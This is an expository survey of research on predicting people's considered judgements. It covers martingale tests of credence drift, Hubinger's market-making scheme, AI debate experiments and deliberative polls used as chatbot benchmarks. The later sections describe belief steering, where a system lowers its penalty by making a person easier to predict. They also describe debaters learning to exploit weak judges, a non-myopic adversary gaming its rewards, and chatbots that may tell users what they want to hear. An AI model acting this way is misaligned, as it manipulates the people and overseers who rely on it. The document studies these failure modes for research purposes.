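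Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test of the idea. Slow judgements were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than they had hoped. They could not rule out that the best two thirds of the volunteers were all equally skilled, so the algorithms had no reliable differences between people to learn. The language models of the time also helped little with reading the questions, because they overfitted such a small dataset. They recommended collecting far more answers from each person and using tasks on which each extra minute of work improves the answer a little. In a pilot on a crowdworking site, they also struggled to find a payment scheme that would stop participants from answering 50% to everything or looking up the Fermi answers.

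### Forecasting one researcher's conclusions

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019), a two-part report, describes a version in which human forecasters predicted the conclusions of Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe did. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded an initial estimate. Nineteen forecasters, recruited mainly through a forecasting mailing list, then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research.

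The organisers drew eight of the ten claims at random, and Van Nostrand spent six hours investigating them. The forecasters did not know which claims would be drawn, so they had a reason to work on all of them. The same would hold if she investigated ten claims out of a hundred, but the organisers would have to pay more for each claim she investigated. A forecaster who wants $10 for an accurate prediction on a claim that is certain to be investigated will want $100 if the chance is one in ten. The method saves the researcher's time but still requires prize money and competent forecasters.

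The second part of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports that the average of the forecasters' predictions scored −0.5 on a logarithmic scale on which 0 is perfect, roughly the score for giving 70% to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates scored about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event 5%. A second group, recruited from a crowdworking site, also scored about −4, but its members put in less effort and did not know whose conclusions they were predicting.

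These scores probably exaggerate how much the forecasters knew. Everyone submitted a probability distribution over Van Nostrand's eventual answer, and a logarithmic score heavily penalises a narrow distribution in the wrong place. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. The organisers suggest these forecasts may have helped mainly by widening the distribution, although the first forecaster on most claims was also one of the best.

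A prediction from the nineteen forecasters cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, counting the value of their time and hers but not the organisers'. The organisers estimated that money spent on forecasters bought about 73% as much information as the same amount spent on her. This implies that the forecasters supplied about 0.73 × 1.2 ≈ 88% of the information she would have supplied.

The organisers call the project an exploration rather than a rigorous experiment. They added the crowdworkers after the main run and doubled the forecasters' payments after seeing the results. In two smaller trials, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, forecasters had predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions poorly. She read the forecasters' sources and arguments, with their probabilities removed, before reaching her conclusions, so the forecasters may have helped bring about the answers they predicted.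 She changed none of her answers when she later saw their probabilities.

They also worry that the claims that are easiest to delegate to forecasters may matter least. If a venture capitalist turns down 99 of every 100 startups, forecasters who always predict a refusal will be right 99% of the time but miss the one investment that pays for all the others.

The estimate of value also assumes that Van Nostrand is unbiased, because it treats her average answer as the truth. One question asked how French wages compared with British ones before the Industrial Revolution. If she consistently underestimated French wages, forecasters would earn more by copying her error, as in reciprocal scoring. A commenter on the report made this objection and suggested paying for useful research instead, since a client can then reward someone for pointing out her bias. The organisers suggest asking forecasters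 for their own beliefs as well as their predictions, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later did. Someone who predicts Van Nostrand accurately and still disagrees with her probably understands her reasons and knows something she does not.

### Why a coherent reasoner cannot predict her own drift

The forecasters could predict where Van Nostrand's credences were heading, but a coherent reasoner cannot do this for herself. If she is at 60% today, the credences she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must average 60%:

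E[credence tomorrow | what she knows today] = credence today

Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected future value equals its current value. Suppose a road-safety researcher is 60% confident that a lower speed limit saved lives, and will read a new study tomorrow. The study has an 80% chance of finding a benefit if the limit saved lives and a 30% chance if it did not. She expects a positive finding with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. By Bayes' rule, that finding would raise her credence to 0.48/0.6 = 0.8, and a negative one would lower it to 0.12/0.4 = 0.3. The average of these credences, weighted by the probability of each finding, is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is her current credence. Her credence is more likely to rise than to fall, but the fall would be larger.

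If someone is 60% confident in a claim today but expects her confidence to average 70% tomorrow, she already has reason to think that 60% is too low. She would also accept bets on which she expects to lose money. She considers 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true, so she would sell one today while expecting to pay 70p to buy it back tomorrow. *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You* compares a good reasoner to a stock market, where traders who foresee tomorrow's opinion act on it immediately and so move today's price.

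In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described how many people become much more worried about AI after trying a new model like GPT-4. Their reaction makes sense if they had not expected AI to improve so quickly. But someone who puts the risk at 1%, and thinks there is a 50% chance they will raise that to 10% or more after trying the next model, should already put it at 5% or higher.

All of this assumes that tomorrow's credence will come from sound reasoning about evidence. If the researcher expects to reach 70% only because campaigners will spend the day wearing her down, tomorrow's credence is the faulty one, and she should stay at 60%.

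The rule covers only changes she can foresee herself, so an AI system that has read more studies than she has may well predict how her credence will change. Suppose it tells her that a week of research would leave her 85% confident. If she trusts both the prediction and the research, she should be 85% confident now, which can save her a week's work.

Economists use the martingale property to test whether people reason coherently. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows that a coherent reasoner's beliefs move, on average, exactly as much as her uncertainty shrinks, where movement is measured by the squared change in a credence p and uncertainty by p(1 − p). In the speed-limit example, the expected movement is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. Uncertainty falls from 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to an average of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.18, which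 is also a change of 0.06. If someone's credence swings back and forth without settling, it moves more than her uncertainty shrinks. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses this test and finds that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence.

Such tests require no truth labels, so researchers can apply them to claims that are hard to verify. But passing them does not make a credence accurate, because someone who answers 50% to every question and never changes her mind passes them all.

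### Predictable drift in language models

Early tests on language models used artificial problems. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) gave models 50 simulated coin flips and had them continue the sequence. Most models' predictions were generally consistent with the martingale property over the next 25 flips but deviated from it significantly over 100.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable drift in more realistic reasoning. Six models worked through forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether to accept papers for a machine learning conference. A separate model, GPT-4o, read their reasoning and estimated their credence at each stage. He and colleagues then fitted the line

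change in credence = M × earlier credence + constant

and called the slope M the Martingale Score. For a coherent reasoner it should be close to zero. If it is positive, the model tends to move further towards whatever it already believed, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. At a slope of 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 moves up by 0.06 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.2.

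The slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting, 0.086 on conference papers and 0.103 on contested opinions, where nobody could check the answers. Instructions to think critically barely changed the average slope, which was 0.072 with them and 0.075 with no instructions. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, the slope was negative in 12 of 18 set-ups, but none of the 18 results differed significantly from zero.

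On forecasting questions, set-ups with more drift also had worse Brier scores. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. A slope of zero went with a slightly better score than that, and a slope of 0.04 went with a worse one. He and colleagues did not find this relationship for conference papers, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a measure of quality.

A positive slope can also occur when a model corrects a first answer that was too cautious. If claims it puts at 60% are true 70% of the time, moving from 60% to 70% makes it more accurate. Many volunteers in the 2018 experiment similarly began near 50%, became more confident in one direction or the other, and were more accurate at the end. Because correction and entrenchment can both produce a positive slope, the argument that the change is harmful depends on the Brier scores. The slope also doesn't detect drift that affects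 every claim equally. If a model raised all its credences by 0.1, the slope would be zero because the constant in the equation would account for the whole change.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. It received no new information between answers, yet its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. Showing it a few of its own ordinary answers beforehand largely removed the drift, and additional training against inconsistency reduced it without lowering the model's accuracy.

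More consistent models are not always better forecasters. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests whether models reach the same probability when the order of the evidence changes. In one group of models, the one with the best Brier score was also the most sensitive to order. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* treats predictable drift as one of seven failures of truth-seeking and finds that training a model against one failure rarely helps with the others.

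### Later work on predicting considered judgements

*Predicting Slow Judgments*, the project page for the 2018 experiment by the research organisation Ought, lists the app that collected the judgements as discontinued. Ought had seen the work as a step towards a larger scheme called iterated distillation and amplification. In that scheme, developers train a fast system to predict a person's careful judgements, give her that system as an assistant, and then train a new system on the better judgements she makes with the assistant's help. Errors that she and her assistant share can survive every round.

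Language models can now read and research a question that no person has answered, which removes one of the main obstacles that existed in 2018. Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, proposes testing AI systems on strategic questions by having them predict what particular experts would say after deliberation. Collecting the experts' answers is still expensive, and the experts' mistakes still limit the method.

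Developers already use models trained on human judgements to replace human raters in narrower tasks. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a model that rates summaries of large public discussions. It agreed with human raters more closely than general-purpose language models did, and it was faster, which matters when a summary must be compared with each of thousands of participants' opinions. The model predicts the ratings people gave, which may differ from those they would give after longer thought.

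Other researchers study how a model's own forecasts change as it gathers evidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) introduces a test of whether forecasts move in the right direction and by the right amount. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) records the probabilities AI agents give as they research a question. One agent put the probability that a price would reach $188 in a particular week at 98%, because it had found a daily high above that level. It then read that only prices after the market's creation counted, and ended at 45%. Another began at 4% on whether a television episode would include the word "leprechaun", and ended at 95% after finding, among other things, a high price on Polymarket. The episode did include the word, so the agent reached the right answer, partly by adopting other people's credences.

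*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* also reports a way to train models on human reasoning without teaching them to copy its conclusions. The reward depends on how many of the considerations in a person's written answer the model also mentions. The model is not penalized for raising points the person missed or for reaching a different conclusion. This training made models better at thinking of relevant considerations but did not clearly improve their judgement about what those considerations implied.

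## Predicting what a person will believe after hearing the arguments

A researcher who investigates a claim on her own may stop before finding the argument that would have changed her mind. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed training a model to predict what a person would believe after hearing every argument that could change her credence. The target is still the person's credence, but a second model searches for the arguments.

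Call the model that makes the predictions the predictor, and the model that writes the arguments the adversary. For a yes-or-no question, training runs as follows:

1. The predictor states the credence it expects the person to hold at the end of the procedure.
2. The adversary, which can query the predictor, writes a text intended to move that prediction as far as possible in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the text and makes a new prediction.
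4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the prediction stops changing or the rounds run out.
5. The person reads all the texts and gives her final credence.

The developer penalises the predictor for how far each of its predictions is from the final credence, and rewards the adversary for how far each text moved the prediction. After training, she keeps only the predictor, which can then answer new questions without anyone reading the arguments.

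### Three rounds on one question

Suppose the official from the speed-limit example takes part in the training, and the question is whether the lower limit has saved lives. The numbers here are invented.

| Round | Adversary's text | Prediction afterwards | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.60 | None |
| 1 | Road deaths fell by a third after the change | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Deaths fell almost as much in neighbouring cities that kept the old limit | 0.45 | 0.35 |
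| 3 | Those cities rebuilt their most dangerous junctions in the same years, so they are a poor comparison | 0.70 | 0.25 |

No fourth text moves the prediction, so the official reads the three texts and settles on 0.72. If the penalty is the squared distance, the penalties for the four predictions are 0.0144, 0.0064, 0.0729 and 0.0004. The prediction of 0.45 was the worst because the predictor treated the text about neighbouring cities as decisive and didn't allow for a rebuttal. Over many questions, the predictor learns to anticipate rebuttals. A fully trained predictor would start near 0.72 and hardly move after the text about neighbouring cities, so the adversary would get almost no reward for that text.

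The name comes from prediction markets, where a market maker continually offers prices to traders. Suppose a contract that pays £1 if a claim is true costs 60p, and a trader with £60 can change the claim's probability. If she can raise it to 0.9, she buys 100 contracts and expects to gain £30. If she can lower it to 0.3, she buys 150 of the opposite contracts at 40p each and expects to gain £45. The further she can move the probability from the price, the more she expects to earn, so the price settles only when it already reflects what such traders could do. In Hubinger's scheme, the claim is that the person will end up agreeing, and traders change its probability by making arguments.

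### What a settled prediction means

The adversary earns a reward for writing text that moves the prediction, so a prediction that a perfect adversary can no longer move has taken every possible argument into account. Hubinger describes such a prediction as an estimate of the person's reflective equilibrium, the point at which no further argument would change her mind. For questions with more than two answers, the predictor gives a probability for each answer the person might write.

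This argument shows that the person's belief has stabilized, not that it is true. To use the predictor to find out what is true, we must also assume that a person who has heard all the arguments ends up close to the truth. Suppose the official distrusts all traffic statistics and nothing could shift her from 0.2. The predictor would learn to answer 0.2, the adversary would find no argument that changed her mind, and the penalty would be zero, even if the evidence supported 0.7. Hubinger acknowledges that people may find some false arguments more convincing than the true ones.

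He hopes that cross-examination will help. Suppose the adversary invents a study in the first round, and the prediction rises from 0.60 to 0.90. In the second round, the adversary can question a saved copy of the model that wrote the text, find a contradiction and report it. The prediction falls back to 0.60, and the adversary receives a reward of 0.30 for the exposure. Once the predictor has learned that such inventions get exposed, they no longer change its prediction, and the adversary has no reason to write them. This works only for lies that a later round can detect. To expose a misleading selection of true facts, the adversary would have to supply the missing facts and persuade the official that they matter.

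The scheme also needs both models to be myopic, meaning each pursues only its reward for the current round. An adversary that maximised its total reward might release information in tiny pieces, because it would be rewarded for every swing in the prediction. Hubinger proposes asking the predictor whether each model is myopic and adding its answer to the penalties. But the predictor estimates what a person would conclude, so any mistakes people make about models would also affect this check.

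### Objections from readers

One commenter on the proposal compared it with AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had described two years earlier. In debate, two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The commenter pointed out that the judge only has to recognise the better of two arguments, whereas the human in market making has to reach the right answer herself.

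Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the person can add only two numbers at a time. In a debate, a debater who defends a false total must also defend a false figure for at least one half of the list. The other debater points to that half, then to the false half within it, and so on. After about ten steps, the person can settle the dispute with one addition. In market making, the person would need to read about a thousand small sums. Irving and colleagues make a similar comparison using complexity theory. A judge with limited time who evaluates answers directly can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof that she can check. With ideal debaters, she can settle questions in PSPACE, which mathematicians believe is a much larger class. The commenter placed market making in NP.

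Hubinger replied that the adversary could quote the predictor's own answers to easier questions. It might write that the predictor's answer is 20,000 for the first half of the list and 31,000 for the second, so the total is 51,000. If the predictor is right about every shorter list, the person needs to do only one addition. But she then has to trust answers she cannot check, and those answers may justify one another circularly. A model could use 2 + 5 = 8 to justify 8 − 5 = 2, and then use 8 − 5 = 2 to justify 2 + 5 = 8. Arithmetic problems can be ordered to avoid this, with shorter sums coming before longer ones. It is much harder to say which simpler questions would settle whether a speed limit saved lives.

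The same commenter doubted that training would reach the equilibrium at all. Suppose 70 of 100 coins show heads, and both models have access to all of them. The person sees only the coins that the adversary reveals, at most ten, and counts each hidden coin as half a head. If the adversary reveals ten at random, she will see about seven heads and estimate 7 + 90 × 0.5 = 52. The predictor has enough information to answer 70, but it scores best by starting at about 52. It can't predict which coin comes next, so each coin changes its prediction by about 0.4 on average, and the adversary keeps earning rewards. Under the supposed equilibrium, where the predictor gives the true answer immediately and never changes it, the adversary would earn nothing. Hubinger answered that an adversary that takes the predictor's earlier answers into account when choosing its texts is not myopic in his sense. The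 commenter expected ordinary training to produce such an adversary anyway.

Another reader imagined a first text so manipulative that the person changes her mind completely and refuses to read anything else. The adversary would earn a large reward, and the predictor could easily predict the result. A third asked about questions that take people far longer to think through than any in the training data. An educated person in 1690 asked whether liberal democracy is a good idea would not have reached a stable view after ten rounds, or perhaps after a lifetime. If training stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to report what people believe at that point. If training stops only when the prediction settles, nobody knows how the predictor will behave on questions that settle much more slowly. Hubinger agreed that the answer depends on facts about neural networks that researchers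 don't yet know.

### Language models in both roles

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version in which a language model also took the person's place. One copy of a model answered a question with reasons and a probability. A second copy wrote an argument intended to shift that probability as far as possible, and the first copy answered again. The copies repeated this until the first had given ten answers or its last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of one another. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the final answers were than the first, averaged over several models in each family.

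| Test | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (everyday knowledge) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Scruples (everyday moral dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| ETHICS, commonsense morality | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Individual results differed widely from the averages. Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model gained 20 points on the justice questions, while the two open-weight GPT models became less accurate on four of the five tests. Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models benefit most because they can follow the arguments but are still uncertain enough to learn from them. Market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes produced a larger improvement over its own starting point.

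The gains may come partly from letting a model think again, since the baseline is its first answer, not a second attempt made without an opponent. The stopping rule is also loose, because it counts a model that answers 0.45, 0.60 and 0.50 as settled even though it has crossed the halfway mark. Gho and colleagues gave the models instructions instead of training them with Hubinger's rewards, so the first copy had no chance to learn to anticipate rebuttals. The experiment provides some evidence that opposing arguments can improve a model's answers, but it doesn't test the equilibrium argument or show where people's beliefs would end up.

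### Do debates move people towards the truth?

Experiments on AI debate come closer to testing Hubinger's assumption, because they measure people's beliefs before and after AI systems argue with each other. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the person hears from only one AI adviser that may be defending the wrong answer.

In 2025, researchers compared debate with a single adviser on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They recruited judges with mainstream views and judges sceptical of those views, and used the language model GPT-4o as both debater and adviser. Judges were 4–10% more accurate with debate than with the single adviser. On COVID-19 claims the advantage was 15.2% for judges with mainstream views and 4.7% for sceptics, and human judges who heard debates were right 70.1% of the time. The debaters relied mainly on conflicting evidence, which appeared in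 about two thirds of debates and about half of consultations.

The researchers also replaced the human judges with language models. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates, about the same as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave it a real participant's background and opinions and shared these with the debaters. They concluded that such models might be able to supervise more advanced AI systems. But the models' training data probably included a great deal about COVID-19, so their accuracy partly reflects what they had learned before the debates.

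Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar subjects in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics such as supersonic aircraft. For each topic they also wrote a true and a false general view, for example that supersonic aircraft had existed or had never existed. About half of the judges began with the false view, which made them more likely to pick the false statement in a pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. In the human experiments, 507 people each judged a single claim.

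The table gives the percentage of correct judgements before and after the judges heard the arguments. The language models in the table received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
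| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People's accuracy improved significantly after a debate (p = 0.028) and did not improve after hearing one adviser, although the adviser made them more confident. However, the debate group's accuracy happened to start well below 50%, so random guessing after the debate would have raised it by almost nine points. The group had only about a hundred judges, so chance could also explain why its final accuracy was above 50%. In another condition, people heard a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests that they had learned something general, but this result was not statistically significant.

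Debate helped GPT-5.2 but made Gemma, a small open-weight model, much worse. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold one of the general views. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was assigned the false view and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was assigned the true one. In both cases its answers moved further towards the assigned view, much like those of the models whose step-by-step reasoning showed belief entrenchment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% with the false view. The models were told both to stay faithful to their assigned view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so some of these results may show how models handle conflicting instructions.

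Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The language models acting as judges probably knew many of the facts from training, so the debaters had little to teach them. Carro and colleagues also found that debate reduced accuracy for a judge close to the debaters in ability and for much weaker ones, which fits earlier evidence that debate works best when the gap in ability is moderate. But debate improved the accuracy of human judges, even though their gap was presumably the largest.

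These results give only limited support to the assumption behind market making. People moved towards the truth on average, but they were still wrong about 42% of the time after a debate. GPT-5.2 judged 85% of claims from the same collection correctly without being given any arguments. To predict the human judges well, it would have to reproduce their errors. Three short turns cover far less than all possible arguments, and people might do better after fifty. They might also lose patience or be persuaded by a false argument.

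An essential premise of debate is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tests something close to this on subjective questions, where a lie means arguing against one's own belief. Models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed, which is consistent with the premise. But in direct comparisons, raters rated arguments against the models' beliefs higher in quality. Models also tended to choose the side that the judge seemed to favour over the one they had previously supported. When debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage whatever the merits of the case, so a predictor trained on such judgements would learn to favour the last speaker.

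### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

People usually consult one AI system and hear no opponent argue against it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 participants on what happens when that system is wrong. They asked everyone the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let participants decline to answer any of them. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered wrongly.

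In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically and the rate still fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect did not depend on people choosing to ask.

People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right. In the three experiments that measured accuracy, when no money was at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI advice to 9.2% with it, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. The share of wrong answers, allowing for those who declined to answer, rose from roughly 45% to 90%. Participants' average confidence, measured in one experiment on a scale from 0 to 100, was 29.6 without the advice and 75.9 with it.

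Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining to answer. In the experiment that repeated these terms before every question, people asked the AI for help 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They declined 8% of questions instead of 2%, but people without AI declined 41%. At these rates, someone with access to the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and someone without it would lose about 3 cents.

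The experiments show how people treat an AI system that is nearly always wrong about a subject on which they have little other information. Nobody has shown that people would stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent if the advice were usually right, and relying on it would then often be sensible. The stakes were also small, and all the questions were about films. Still, the results suggest a risk in using people's credences as labels. A person who would have reported 0.5 because she did not know may report 0.75 after reading a fluent answer, and her label will look more informative although she knows no more than before.

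### Belief steering

Under the credence target, the expected penalty for a forecast has two parts: its squared distance from the credence that the system expects, and the variance of the person's credence, which no forecast can reduce. But if she reads a text s that the system has written, her credence H depends on it. For a forecast f and a system that knows X, the penalty becomes

(f − E[H | X, s])² + Var(H | X, s).

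The system can now lower the first part by choosing the right forecast and the second by writing a text that makes the person easier to predict. This is belief steering, in which a system scored on a person's credence improves its score by changing that credence.

Suppose the official could read a balanced summary of the evidence on speed limits. She might find the comparison with neighbouring cities convincing and end with a credence of 0.5, or reject it and end with 0.9. If both are equally likely, the best forecast is 0.7 and the expected penalty is 0.04. A one-sided summary that omits the neighbouring cities would leave her at 0.94 or 0.96, so a forecast of 0.95 would have an expected penalty of only 0.0001. If the evidence supports 0.7, the one-sided summary leaves her badly overconfident but reduces the system's penalty by a factor of 400.

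A forecast can also steer without any argument, if the person defers to it. Suppose she starts at h and moves a fraction w of the way towards the system's forecast. Her final credence is (1 − w)h + wf, and the penalty is

(1 − w)²(f − h)².

If she starts at 0.5, hears a forecast of 0.9 and moves three quarters of the way, she ends at 0.8. The penalty is 0.01, compared with 0.16 if she had ignored the forecast. If she defers completely, w is 1 and every forecast gets a perfect score, however wrong it is.

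This can happen without the system planning to manipulate anyone. If it produces both balanced and one-sided summaries during training, and the one-sided ones are followed by smaller penalties, training will make them more common. (A model can also learn to imitate a human evaluator's mistakes without influencing her.) The truth target removes the incentive to manipulate for claims about the past, since nothing a system writes today can change whether a speed limit saved lives over the last ten years. The incentive remains for some claims about the future, because some forecasts change the outcomes they describe.

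Hubinger's design offers some protection by separating prediction from the choice of arguments. The predictor writes no arguments, so during training it cannot make the person more predictable by choosing what she reads. The adversary chooses what she reads, but it is not rewarded when the predictor is accurate. However, this trains the adversary to be good at changing people's minds, and the predictor is not rewarded for resisting a manipulation whose result it can foresee. The separation also ends when the developer deploys the predictor, because the official then reads its forecasts. If she is told that she would eventually believe the claim with 95% confidence, she may simply adopt that number.

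Hubinger notes this possibility and wants the predictor to behave like a counterfactual oracle, a system that answers as though nobody would act on its answer. A developer could encourage this by hiding the predictions from a random sample of people and scoring the system only on those people's credences. But these people must still read the adversary's texts to hear the arguments, so hiding the predictions does not protect them from manipulation in the texts. It is also hard to confirm that a trained model behaves as intended when people do see its answers.

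In a debate, an opponent can point out what a one-sided text omits. But the opponents in the human experiments had not been trained to persuade those particular judges. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes, known as judge hacking. They also cite research reporting that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win.

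Several judges may be harder to exploit than one. When Carro and colleagues combined people's judgements after debates, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debates did not improve accuracy further. Panels of language models gained little from voting, and in panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed the debates. The judges in these panels also had different assigned backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of backgrounds helped.

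A developer could instead keep only the judgements that people hold with high confidence. In the human experiments, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges. Only 27.6% of the judgements met that threshold, and the filter would work poorly wherever a single persuasive adviser raises confidence without improving accuracy. The film experiments showed that paying people for correct answers makes them rely less on bad advice, but the organisers could pay only because they already knew the answers.

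## Human deliberation as the standard

Some questions, such as whether the government should give every adult $1,000 a month, have no answer that anyone can look up. A developer who wants to know if an AI system improves or distorts people's views on such a question needs something to compare those views with. One candidate is what people think after a good discussion.

Political scientists have been organising such discussions since the 1980s, when James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then talk in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again. The second survey is meant to show what the whole public would think if it had the time and information. But participants usually rate their support for a policy from 0 to 10 instead of giving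 a probability, and such a rating combines beliefs about what the policy would do with views about what matters.

### Deliberative polls as a yardstick for chatbots

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used these polls to judge how chatbots influence people. They took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, climate policy, voting rules and chatbot design from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and recorded each person's views on one topic. Each participant then talked to one of six language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three quarters discussed the topic and the rest discussed travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Conversations about the topic lasted ten minutes on average, and afterwards the participants gave their views again.

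For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after these conversations with the average change in the original poll. These were positively correlated for the questions on American politics (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01). They found no such correlation among the people who had discussed travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so using a chatbot or answering the survey twice does not explain the result. The six models had similar effects, although participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities.

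Hewitt and colleagues infer that the models' influence is broadly good for people's understanding. Participants in a deliberative poll hear opposing views and balanced information, so they probably change their minds for reasons they accept. If a chatbot moves people in the same direction, that is some reason to trust its influence. People who disagree about the right tax rate can still agree that the poll was a fair way to think about the question.

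A correlation is a loose test of this because it ignores any shift that affects all proposals equally. Suppose a poll changes support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1, and a chatbot changes it by +2, +1 and 0. The correlation is perfect, but the chatbot left support for every proposal one point higher than the poll did. The p-values also show only that the association is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is strong.

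The conversations also differed from the polls in their effect on disagreement. The standard deviation of people's answers fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, though this rise did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

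In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt advise developers against training models to reproduce the polls' changes in opinion. They say that a zero or negative correlation with the polls should cause concern, but that a perfect one is not the goal. A model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. Rewarding models for matching the polls would reward those methods too, which is a form of belief steering. A model might also improve on a poll by supplying a fact the organisers had left out, and the benchmark would count this against it.

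### What moves opinion in a deliberating group

Dale and colleagues acknowledge that their standard assumes a different random sample of people would have changed their minds in roughly the same way. Whether this is true depends on what changes people's minds in these groups.

In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two online polls that Stanford researchers ran with Meta. In 2022, 6,342 people in 32 countries discussed bullying and safety in virtual worlds. In 2023, 1,529 people in four countries discussed generative AI. The American part of the 2023 event is one of the four polls that Hewitt and colleagues used. Control groups answered both surveys but received no briefing and joined no discussion.

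The researchers used the variance of people's answers to measure whether disagreement grew. They also checked, for every pair of participants, whether the one who had supported a proposal more strongly beforehand still did so afterwards. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it, so a correlation of 0.248 means that 37.6% of pairs reversed. The table gives the share that reversed, calculated from the median correlation in each group.

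| | Virtual worlds, 2022 | Generative AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 71 | 44 |
| Questions on which disagreement grew, with deliberation | 39% | 9% |
| Questions on which disagreement grew, control group | 3% | 2% |
| Pairs that reversed, with deliberation | 38% | 34% |
| Pairs that reversed, control group | 35% | 31% |

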